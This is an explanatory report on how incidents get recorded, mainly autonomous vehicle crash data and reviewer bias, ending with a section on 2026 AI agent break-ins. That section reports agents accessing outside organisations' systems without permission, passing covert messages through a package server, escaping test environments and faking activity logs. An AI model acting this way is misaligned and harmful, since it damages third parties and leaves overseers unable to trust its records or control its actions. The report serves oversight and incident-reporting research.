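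NHTSA also warns that first reports can be incomplete. A carmaker may know within minutes that an airbag deployed but not whether anyone was hurt. It must send an update if it learns more, but the order doesn't require it to seek more information. Companies can also ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions they designed it for. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether an old crash is relevant to the current system.

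### Whether vehicles have a denominator problem

Santoro calls autonomous vehicles "the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist". He argues that reporting rules, vehicle registers and telematics let regulators observe both crashes and miles driven, and so compare crash rates across companies, places and periods.

Companies can measure their vehicles' mileage, but the federal order doesn't require them to disclose it or their fleet size. NHTSA therefore publishes crash counts without adjusting them for exposure. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They judged that 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes were or might have been serious enough to report to the police, but they couldn't calculate a rate because they had no comparable mileage for Cruise.

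State rules fill some of the gap. For example, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used mileage that companies had reported to Californian regulators to compare crash rates in San Francisco with those of human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo had reported about a million driverless miles and Cruise three quarters of a million. Such figures cover one state, and at the time they covered very few miles.

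Researchers can compare the mix of crash types even without mileage data. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort all operators' crash reports by crash type, and compared the driverless crashes with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles from 2021 to 2024. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones, depending on which driverless crashes the analysis counted as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across the path of another, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46.

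The share of crashes of each type doesn't indicate whether automated vehicles or human drivers crash more often. If 10% of a fleet's crashes involve a single vehicle, compared with 25% for human drivers, the fleet may be better at staying on the road. It may also have just as many single-vehicle crashes per mile and many more collisions with other cars. Mileage data is needed to tell which is true, so Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month, location and type of operation.

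### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its published mileage has made two large comparisons possible.

The first, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), examined 56.7 million miles driven with no one behind the wheel. It divided crashes into 11 types and built the human benchmark from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. According to Jang's summary, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly. An earlier study by the same group, over 7.1 million miles, found 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury.

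The second comparison, by Teoh and colleagues, covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Its human benchmark is police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, over about 222 billion miles. The researchers left out freeways, where driverless Waymo vehicles didn't yet operate.

The three researchers also had to make the two sets of crashes comparable, because Waymo reported collisions far smaller than those people report to the police. They read the account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

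A simple rule based on towing wouldn't have worked, because operators tow an automated vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did.

Waymo reported 372 driverless crashes. The researchers judged 25 of them reportable to the police and another 39 possibly reportable, and counted all 64. This gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

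Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, which is compatible with anything from 0.6 to 11 crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate would still be 67% lower if human drivers had split their miles between the four cities as Waymo did, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result.

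Road type could explain some of the difference. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has mileage by speed limit for both groups, so the researchers couldn't adjust for this.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which funded the study by Teoh and colleagues, is a nonprofit backed by the insurance industry, according to The Drive's *Waymo's self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers*. The study by Kusano and colleagues is best read as Waymo's assessment of itself, because its mileage came from Waymo's own reports, according to Teoh and colleagues. The insurance institute's study is a useful check but not a fully independent one, because it covers mostly the same miles and takes both the mileage and the crash reports from Waymo. Two of its authors had also worked with Kusano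 and Scanlon on a checklist for such comparisons. Still, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold to produce the whole difference in crash rates.

Insurance claims provide another check, because an injured person can claim whether or not the police wrote a report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a Waymo study that found nine property damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, which were 88% and 92% below the human benchmark. Because there were only two injury claims, the upper bound on Waymo's injury claim rate is about three times the observed rate, so the true reduction in injury claims could be as small as 75%.

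### Human crashes that the police never hear about

The largest correction in these comparisons is for crashes that human drivers don't report. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that US drivers failed to report more than half of all crashes and about a third of injury crashes to the police in 2019. A driver who dents another car may settle in cash, whereas a driverless taxi records the dent and its operator is legally required to report it.

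Kusano and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of the missing crashes to the human total, while Teoh and colleagues remove the minor crashes from Waymo's. The table shows the figures from the second study with neither correction, one of them, or both, assuming that human drivers report exactly half of their crashes.

| Correction | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo compared with human drivers |
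|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 4.1 | 83% higher |
| Add unreported human crashes | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8% lower |
| Remove Waymo's minor crashes | 1.3 | 4.1 | 68% lower |
| Both | 1.3 | 8.1 | 84% lower |

Without a correction, Waymo appears nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers. Applying both corrections makes it look too safe, because one removes its minor crashes while the other adds minor crashes back to the human count.

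The second row depends heavily on the assumed share of human crashes that go unreported. If human drivers leave 40% of their crashes unreported, their true rate is 6.8 per million and Waymo's is 10% higher. At 60%, the human rate is 10.2 and Waymo's is 27% lower. Overestimating the share therefore makes Waymo look safer than it is, and underestimating it has the opposite effect. The federal estimate also may not include contacts as slight as some of those in Waymo's reports, in which case even the corrected comparison is unfair to Waymo.

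The uncertainty is smaller for injury crashes. If people report two thirds of them, correcting for the unreported third raises the human rate from about 1.5 to 2.2 per million miles. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty further by comparing only crashes with serious injuries or deployed airbags, which people usually report, but there are few of these.

In the third row, the researchers may have removed crashes that people would have reported. They removed 308 of Waymo's 372 crashes, and Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if 139 of those 308 (45%) were reportable. An error that large seems unlikely.

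A smaller error is possible. Across all companies, police involvement was recorded for 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged unreportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the reportable ones. These amount to about 180 crashes in total, more than the 159 they counted as reportable or possibly reportable. This doesn't support their view that the method overstates how many crashes people would report. It doesn't prove that the count is too low either, because officers may have attended some crashes without writing a report. If 16% of the 308 Waymo crashes judged unreportable were in fact reportable, Waymo's rate would be 2.3 per million, or 44% below the human rate.

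### Outcomes that are still too rare

The overall difference is large enough that most of these errors would not eliminate it, but there is much less evidence for particular kinds of crash. The last column below gives Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate, so a value below 1 means Waymo's rate was lower.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
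| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo runs into the back of another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of Waymo's | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Collision with a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |
| Fatal crash | 0 | 0 (no interval given) |

Waymo's vehicles ran into other cars only twice, when about 22 such crashes would have been expected from human drivers, so the reduction is clear despite the small count. For crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the intervals include both a large reduction and a large increase. The study's abstract reports that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's vehicles 40% less often, but the interval for that figure includes no difference.

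The injury figure is a reliable count, but it doesn't show how well the car protects a passenger. Waymo's vehicle was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimated that, across all driverless operators, this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes an injury. Fewer injuries still benefit the public, though Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could cancel that benefit by putting more traffic on the road.

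Deaths are still the hardest outcome to judge. In the same areas, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have expected 1.1 fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. By the rule of three, it would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human one. RAND's figure is higher, at 275 million miles, because it used a lower human rate, which counted deaths on all roads rather than every vehicle involved in a fatal crash on city streets.

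According to Jang's insurance paper, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. Researchers can therefore begin to test the fatality rate once they have compiled the later crashes, but a single fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 215 million miles. They would also have to assume that the 2021 and 2026 software are equally safe.

### Tesla's late reports

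Waymo owns its vehicles and monitors them closely, whereas Tesla has sold cars with driver assistance to private owners and depends on data connections to learn what happens to them. In a letter of 25 September 2025, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, NHTSA told Tesla that it had opened an audit of the company's crash reporting and listed 123 reports that Tesla had apparently filed late. Many were filed several months or more after the crash, although the rules required Tesla to report such crashes within one or five days of learning about them.

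In the letter, NHTSA asked when Tesla had first heard of each crash and what had caused the delay. Preliminary information suggested that faulty communication modules in some cars had affected how Tesla received the data. NHTSA also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021. The agency had received claims that customers told Tesla about crashes involving its assistance systems and that Tesla might never have reported them.

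In a second version of *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 10 October, NHTSA added that it understood some of the data sources Tesla used to find reportable crashes had not been identifying them as intended, and that Tesla had begun searching older data for crashes it had missed. NHTSA asked whether that search was complete and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. According to the headline of the news article NHTSA cited, Tesla blamed that crash on a drunk driver. The new deadline for answers was 21 November 2025.

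These letters contain questions and allegations, not findings that Tesla broke the rules, but they show how an automated record can fail unnoticed. If a program that searches for crashes stops working, it finds fewer crashes, which looks exactly like an improvement in safety. An evaluator who calculated Tesla's crash rate before the late reports arrived would have got too low a figure, and nothing in the data would have shown the error.

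According to some of the late reports, Tesla learned of the crash from unusual sources, including a privacy request, an employee's remark and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents. Somebody outside the normal process apparently had to point out these crashes. An evaluator could treat crashes found in these ways as a second list and use capture–recapture to estimate how many the automated system missed.

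### Crashes that destroy the recorder

A severe crash may destroy the equipment that would have reported it, whereas a late report can still correct the count. In a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal noted that Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication systems can prevent some events from being captured. Citing Phillip Koopman, who had written about Tesla's safety data, they added that this had reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

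Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance that a crash is missing from the data depends on what its record would have shown. Suppose a carmaker's vehicles have 1,000 crashes in which an airbag deploys, 950 moderate and 50 severe. The communication system survives 98% of the moderate crashes but only 40% of the severe ones.

| | Crashes that occurred | Crashes recorded | Capture probability |
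|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Severe | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95% |

Severe crashes need their own capture probability. The carmaker could truthfully say that its system records 95% of all crashes, but an evaluator who applied that figure to severe crashes would divide the 20 recorded by 0.95 and estimate 21, when there were 50.

The order defines notice broadly, so if Tesla learns from a newspaper or a lawsuit that someone died in one of its cars with the assistance system on, it must report the crash even if the car sent no data. A company will probably hear about most deaths eventually. Establishing that the system was on is harder, because the driver may be dead and the data lost. Severe crashes without a death are less likely to make the news.

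NHTSA's audit only partly addresses this. The first letter's question about communication faults covers components that didn't work as designed, and a footnote excludes damage caused by the crash itself. In June 2026, the senators asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated how many crashes Tesla's telemetry might miss because of such damage.

The senators also objected to how Tesla presents its data to the public. Their letter, citing a Reuters investigation, says that Tesla's safety statistics attribute a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If the car drifts towards a barrier with the system on and the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA but doesn't count it against the system. The senators also wrote that Tesla compared its own crashes with deployed airbags to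 national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a much broader category. This makes the human crash rate look higher relative to Tesla's, and any crashes that Tesla's telemetry missed widen the gap further.

An evaluator can look for the missing crashes in records that don't depend on the car. The federal government keeps a database of fatal crashes, and police and insurers have files on many others. Comparing Tesla's reports with a sample of severe crashes from these records would show how many are missing, although the records may not show whether the assistance system was on. A carmaker could also investigate every car that stops transmitting while moving and doesn't reconnect. Most of these cars will have driven into a garage or lost their signal, but the rest may include crashes that the car couldn't report automatically.

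## How far a record depends on who writes it

Even when a failure is recorded, its description depends on who recorded it. Observer dependence is the extent to which a record would differ if another person or organisation had made it. It can change how severe an event looks, who seems to have caused it, and whether it counts as a failure.

### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has collected reports on how often test drivers have to take over from automated vehicles. The reports for the year to November 2025 covered more than 9 million miles, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

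The rule behind these reports, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode when the technology had failed or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take control immediately.

The second condition leaves a lot of room for judgement. Suppose a test car approaches a wobbling cyclist and the driver brakes. If the car was about to brake by itself, safety didn't require the takeover and the company had nothing to report. But nobody saw what the car would have done, because the driver stepped in. The company can replay the scene in a simulator, but the answer depends on how well its own software predicts the car and the cyclist.

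Brad Templeton's blog post *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* separates takeovers that prevent a collision or a traffic violation from those in which the driver is only being careful. Aurora, a self-driving company, similarly separated takeovers in its own records by drivers who feared an unsafe situation from those it had planned in advance because the software could not yet handle what was coming.

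The 2019 figures show what happens when people use such a record as a ranking. Most of these figures come from VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*.

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 0.076 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 |
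| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 |

Aurora's rate was about 140 times Waymo's, but the two companies tested in different ways. In *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, Urmson (2020), the company's chief executive, explained that Aurora did most of its testing in simulation and drove on roads to collect data in difficult places. He wrote that its cars met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians per mile as in 2018. Aurora's disengagement rate hardly changed, from 11.5 to 10.6, but the software may have improved a great deal because the test became harder. Aurora also attributed a quarter of its 142 disengagements to a single software problem, so they were not all independent failures.

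Baidu reported a lower disengagement rate than Waymo, but with only six disengagements the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.11 per 1,000 miles, which is above Waymo's rate. A year earlier, Baidu had reported 4.86 per 1,000 miles, nearly 90 times its later rate. Better software, easier routes or a narrower view of what safety required could each explain some of that fall. Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving cars quoted in Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, said that a company wanting to look better could drive many easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere.

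### The dispute over the reports

Waymo said the disengagement rate gave no relevant insight into what its system could do, and Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it a "myth" that the rate showed whether a vehicle was ready for commercial use, according to Claims Journal. Urmson warned that if the public judges a company by its disengagements, test drivers may feel pressure not to take over. The recorded rate would then fall even as testing became more dangerous.

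There was also a good case for keeping the reports, because they were the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog said that crash and disengagement reports gave people "a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The group's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* used the reports to argue that the vehicles weren't ready to drive without a human. That argument requires less precise data than a ranking does, because if drivers often had to prevent accidents, the vehicles needed drivers, even if nobody knew the exact rate.

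The DMV itself said the reports weren't meant for comparing companies. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, thought some of the industry's objections were valid but others disingenuous, because the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each takeover. *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*, a comment from the law firm Fenwick, partly blamed the state for giving companies too little guidance on how to word their descriptions.

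### What California requires now

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, hard braking and driverless vehicles that get stuck in traffic.

The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports hadn't provided meaningful safety insights. It described them as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the old rule covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If the department in charge of the rule could describe it so differently from its text, companies probably applied it differently too.

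California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company testing with human drivers to report monthly on every takeover in response to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably, whatever the company's simulations predict would have happened otherwise. This only partly settles the case of the wobbling cyclist, because someone still has to decide whether the driver was responding to a malfunction or just being careful.

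The rule on hard braking requires almost no judgment. A company must report an event if the automated system slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Software can apply this rule to every mile driven, and two companies with the same data should get the same count.

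But a hard stop may be the right response to a child running into the road, while a car that hits the child without braking produces no braking event. The speed limit also excludes the slow streets where nearly half of the Waymo crashes studied by Teoh and colleagues occurred. Because collecting the information by hand would have been burdensome, the DMV dropped a proposal to make companies describe everything that contributed to each braking event, which left a consistent count with little information about causes.

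Companies must also report their autonomous test miles every month, so evaluators will at least have a denominator for incident rates. The new monthly duties start 120 days after the rules take effect, so late August 2026 at the earliest.

### How operators fill in crash reports

Companies also differ in how they fill out the crash reports that federal law requires. Jang reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 distinct crashes from 2021 to 2026, mainly by removing older versions, duplicates and crashes in parking lots. The comparison with human drivers uses the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024.

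Waymo enters "None" as the driver type for its driverless cars, but Cruise entered a remote operator for its own. The obvious search for driverless cars, which looks for "None", finds 456 crashes in the comparison period, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators gives 576 crashes, 121 of them from other companies. Neither choice is clearly right, since a remote operator may have been steering the car.

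The choice of definition changes the range for collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path. The range given earlier, 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, uses the wider definition. With "None" alone, it falls to between 0.09 and 0.32. Both ranges show a reduction, but someone using the second would be describing one company's cars as if they were the whole industry's.

Towing causes a similar problem, since fleet operators also tow cars with only slight damage. Of the 828 crashes, 243 are serious if any tow counts, and 119 if only a tow of the other party's vehicle does. Both figures also include crashes with injuries or deployed airbags.

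The choice of which tows to count can make a safety problem appear where none exists. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes remained, and the share of same-direction sideswipes fell from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times.

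### What the written accounts leave out

Each report also contains an account written by the operator. Jang had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read these accounts and decide whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Under its instructions, any one of several facts was enough for a "yes", including an injury, a deployed airbag or police attendance. The reports also have separate fields for these facts, but the model couldn't see those fields.

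| Fact recorded in a separate field | Crashes | Rated "not reportable", with no mention of the fact in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Airbag deployed | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Police agency named | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

In nearly half of the crashes for which the operator had named a police agency, the model answered "no" when asked whether anyone would have called the police. It missed a police presence mentioned in the account in only three of these cases. In the rest, the operators had left the police out of their accounts, and the instructions told the model to answer "no" unless it found positive evidence.

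Human readers also can't recover a fact that is missing from the record. Such omissions may partly explain why police were involved in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged unreportable.

The model made a different kind of mistake when classifying which vehicle struck the other. According to the fields that record where the vehicles touched, the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only seven of those. Using the model's classifications lowered the share of crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other from 10.7% to 4.1%.

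Jang's explanation is that the model followed the operator's framing, although it was instructed to go by the point of contact and ignore fault. For example, an operator might write that another driver "cut in and made contact with" its car, when the front of its car had hit the side of the other. A reader who relied on these accounts would get a flattering picture of automated vehicles, even if no operator had lied.

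Jang therefore used the contact fields for rear-end crashes. In serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them (95% interval, 5 to 23). For human drivers the figure is 100. The finding that automated vehicles are rarely the striking vehicle therefore doesn't depend on the model, but the ratio would overstate the difference from human drivers if abrupt braking made other drivers hit automated vehicles more often.

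### How often readers agree

Agreement with the separate fields varied widely by question. The model did best on facts that an account either states or omits, and worst where it had to interpret a sequence of events.

| Question | Crashes scored | Agreement with the fields |
|---|---|---|
| Was it on a public road? | 2,607 | 99.6% |
| How severe was the worst injury? | 623 | 97.9% |
| Did an airbag deploy? | 1,050 | 95.3% |
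| Was the automated vehicle striking or struck? | 1,604 | 86.7% |
| What type of crash was it? | 1,685 | 74.4% |

The 86.7% is less impressive given the 19 missed crashes out of 26. If automated vehicles do the striking in about one crash in nine, a reader who always answers "struck" will be right about 89% of the time but will never find a crash in which the automated vehicle did the striking, the kind that matters most. The injury figure also covers only the quarter of crashes that Jang could score.

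The fields are also imperfect because operators fill them in. Police data have the same weakness, and *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) notes that researchers have documented errors in the coded crash fields they use as a reference.

Statisticians correct for agreement by luck with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 chatbot answers and each call 10 dangerous, but only five answers are on both lists. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither flagged, or 90% of the answers. If each had flagged 10 at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average. Kappa adjusts for this chance agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

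The failure rate in this example is 5% if both reviewers must flag an answer, 10% if the company employs only one of them, and 15% if either is enough. Capture–recapture wouldn't show which rate is right, because the reviewers read the same answers and disagreed about what counts as dangerous.

Medical researchers have measured this kind of disagreement for decades. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reported that physicians agreed fairly well on whether medical care had injured a patient (kappa 0.61) but much less on whether negligence was the cause (kappa 0.24).

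Reviewers also disagree about whether a harm was preventable. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer had 14 trained physicians review 111 hospital deaths. When one reviewer rated a death probably or definitely preventable, a second reviewer agreed 16% of the time and rated it definitely not preventable 18% of the time. If an AI company asks one engineer whether its system caused a harm, the answer may depend heavily on which engineer it asks.

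Agreement between people and language models is harder to judge from published totals. Jang applied the model to roughly the same crashes that Teoh and colleagues used. The model rated 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the human readers. These totals are fairly close, but the model and the people could have picked different crashes.

### Knowing how it ended

Most people who classify an incident already know how it ended, and this changes their judgement in two ways.

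Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about one third. Others read the same account with an added sentence saying the British had won, and gave a British victory a probability of more than half. In a further experiment, people who had been told the result still showed the effect when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

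An evaluator who reads a chatbot's dangerous answer after a customer has fallen ill may feel that anyone would have spotted the mistake. The evaluator may then assume that customers report most such answers, and so overestimate the capture probability and set the safety margin too low.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

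If AI reviewers behave the same way, they will record the same dangerous chatbot answer as a serious failure when someone gets hurt and as a minor one when the customer ignores it. A run of luck would then look like an improvement in the system. Severity ratings are especially prone to this bias because they often mix how bad the result was with how bad it could have been.

### Making records less dependent on the observer

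Jang's data most directly support fixed triggers. To test the model, Jang made small changes to 50 accounts. Adding a trigger listed in the instructions, such as an injury or a deployed airbag, moved the rating towards "reportable" in 94% to 100% of cases. The model was less reliable at ignoring changes that should have made no difference. These altered its rating in about 18% of cases, and renaming the operator did so in 14%. Some of these shifts may be random variation between runs.

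A chatbot company could therefore replace the instruction "record dangerous answers" with "record every answer that recommends combining two products on this list". Reviewers would apply the new instruction more consistently, but they would miss any dangerous combination that isn't on the list, so they would still need a category for other dangerous answers.

Structured fields prompt writers for facts they might otherwise leave out, as the operators left the police out of their accounts. The fields only work if everyone fills them in the same way. California's new templates come with a data dictionary that defines the format and units of each entry, and a federal definition of "driverless" would have spared analysts the confusion between Waymo and Cruise. A form should also offer "unknown" as well as "no", so that readers don't take missing information as evidence that nothing happened.

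In double coding, two people classify each case separately. This shows how much the count depends on the reviewer, although both reviewers can still be wrong. They should record their answers before they discuss the case. Hofer, Bernstein and colleagues (2000) found in *Discussion Between Reviewers Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review of Hospital Quality* that physicians who discussed a case agreed more with their partner afterwards, but no more with other pairs.

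Running the same language model twice isn't a good substitute, because both runs may follow the operator's framing. A person can instead check the cases where the model and the structured fields disagree. That check would have caught all 19 missed striking crashes. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* cites early research on injury records in which computer coding improved monitoring when a human stayed involved.

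Blind review means hiding whatever could sway the reviewer, such as the company's name or the outcome. The experiments on hindsight and outcome bias are good evidence for it, since Fischhoff found that asking people to disregard the outcome didn't work. For a chatbot, someone could cut each transcript off before the customer's reaction and mix the incidents with ordinary sessions on the same subject. Reviewers then have to judge the answers alone, without knowing which customers fell ill. The number of ordinary sessions they flag also gives a first indication of how many failures went unreported.

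## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running commands and browsing the web. Some of the break-ins stayed hidden for months, although they should have been easier to record than a chatbot's bad advice because developers can log every command an agent runs.

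The dates for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The dates for Anthropic come from its post *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Break-in | Happened | Developer learned | Disclosed | Delay from event to disclosure | Found through |
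|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 5 and 10 days | Hugging Face's own detection, then an alert at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Search of past test runs |
| OpenAI's agents on a German website | May | – | 4 September | 3 to 4 months | Reuters report |
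| OpenAI's agent on Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September, to the government | 12 weeks | – |
| Google's case | May | – | September | 3 to 5 months | – |

Meta's incident came to light in August. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, which also reported the German case, wrote that Meta's AI had gained unauthorised access to outside production systems.

### Hugging Face noticed first

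Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, according to KQED, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, which had been looking for material to help them solve a hacking test.

OpenAI learned of the connection to the Hugging Face break-in through an alert about a later attack. On 19 July, while agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Without the later attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn of the first one.

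OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put it. The technical report describes three:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use a server meant for software packages as a message board.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the same server to pass messages, but advised that the run didn't need to stop.
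- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

People noticed something each time, but the main obstacle came later, when staff handled the warnings as problems with a test or a server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. If an evaluator had asked in early July for a list of incidents in which agents escaped their test environment, the list might well have been empty.

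OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which software reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI said so after it knew what to look for. A correct alarm also achieves little if staff let the run continue, as they did after the June alert. The new software may therefore matter less than a new rule that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

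OpenAI looked back through one training run and found that the rate of more serious unauthorised messages between agents, such as those sharing data, had risen sharply. The overall rate of unauthorised messages had stayed roughly constant, so a count of all of them would not have shown the rise.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident independently. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they looked only at events between 7 and 13 July, whereas Mission Local gives the period as 18 days starting on 26 June. Neither period includes the warning in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The dates when OpenAI learned of each warning therefore come from the company's own account.

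METR found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. An agent that hides its actions well is less likely to be counted, so the missing cases may be the worst ones, as with cars whose recorders don't survive severe crashes. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the way such models are trained gives the models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this.

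Hugging Face's records were a useful check because OpenAI's agents didn't write them. Both companies had found the same stolen credentials and outside storage account, which made the connection much more convincing than either company's logs could have alone.

### Anthropic's search

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing transcripts of its own past hacking tests. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped all such tests the same day after finding signs that its model Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, and it eventually reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

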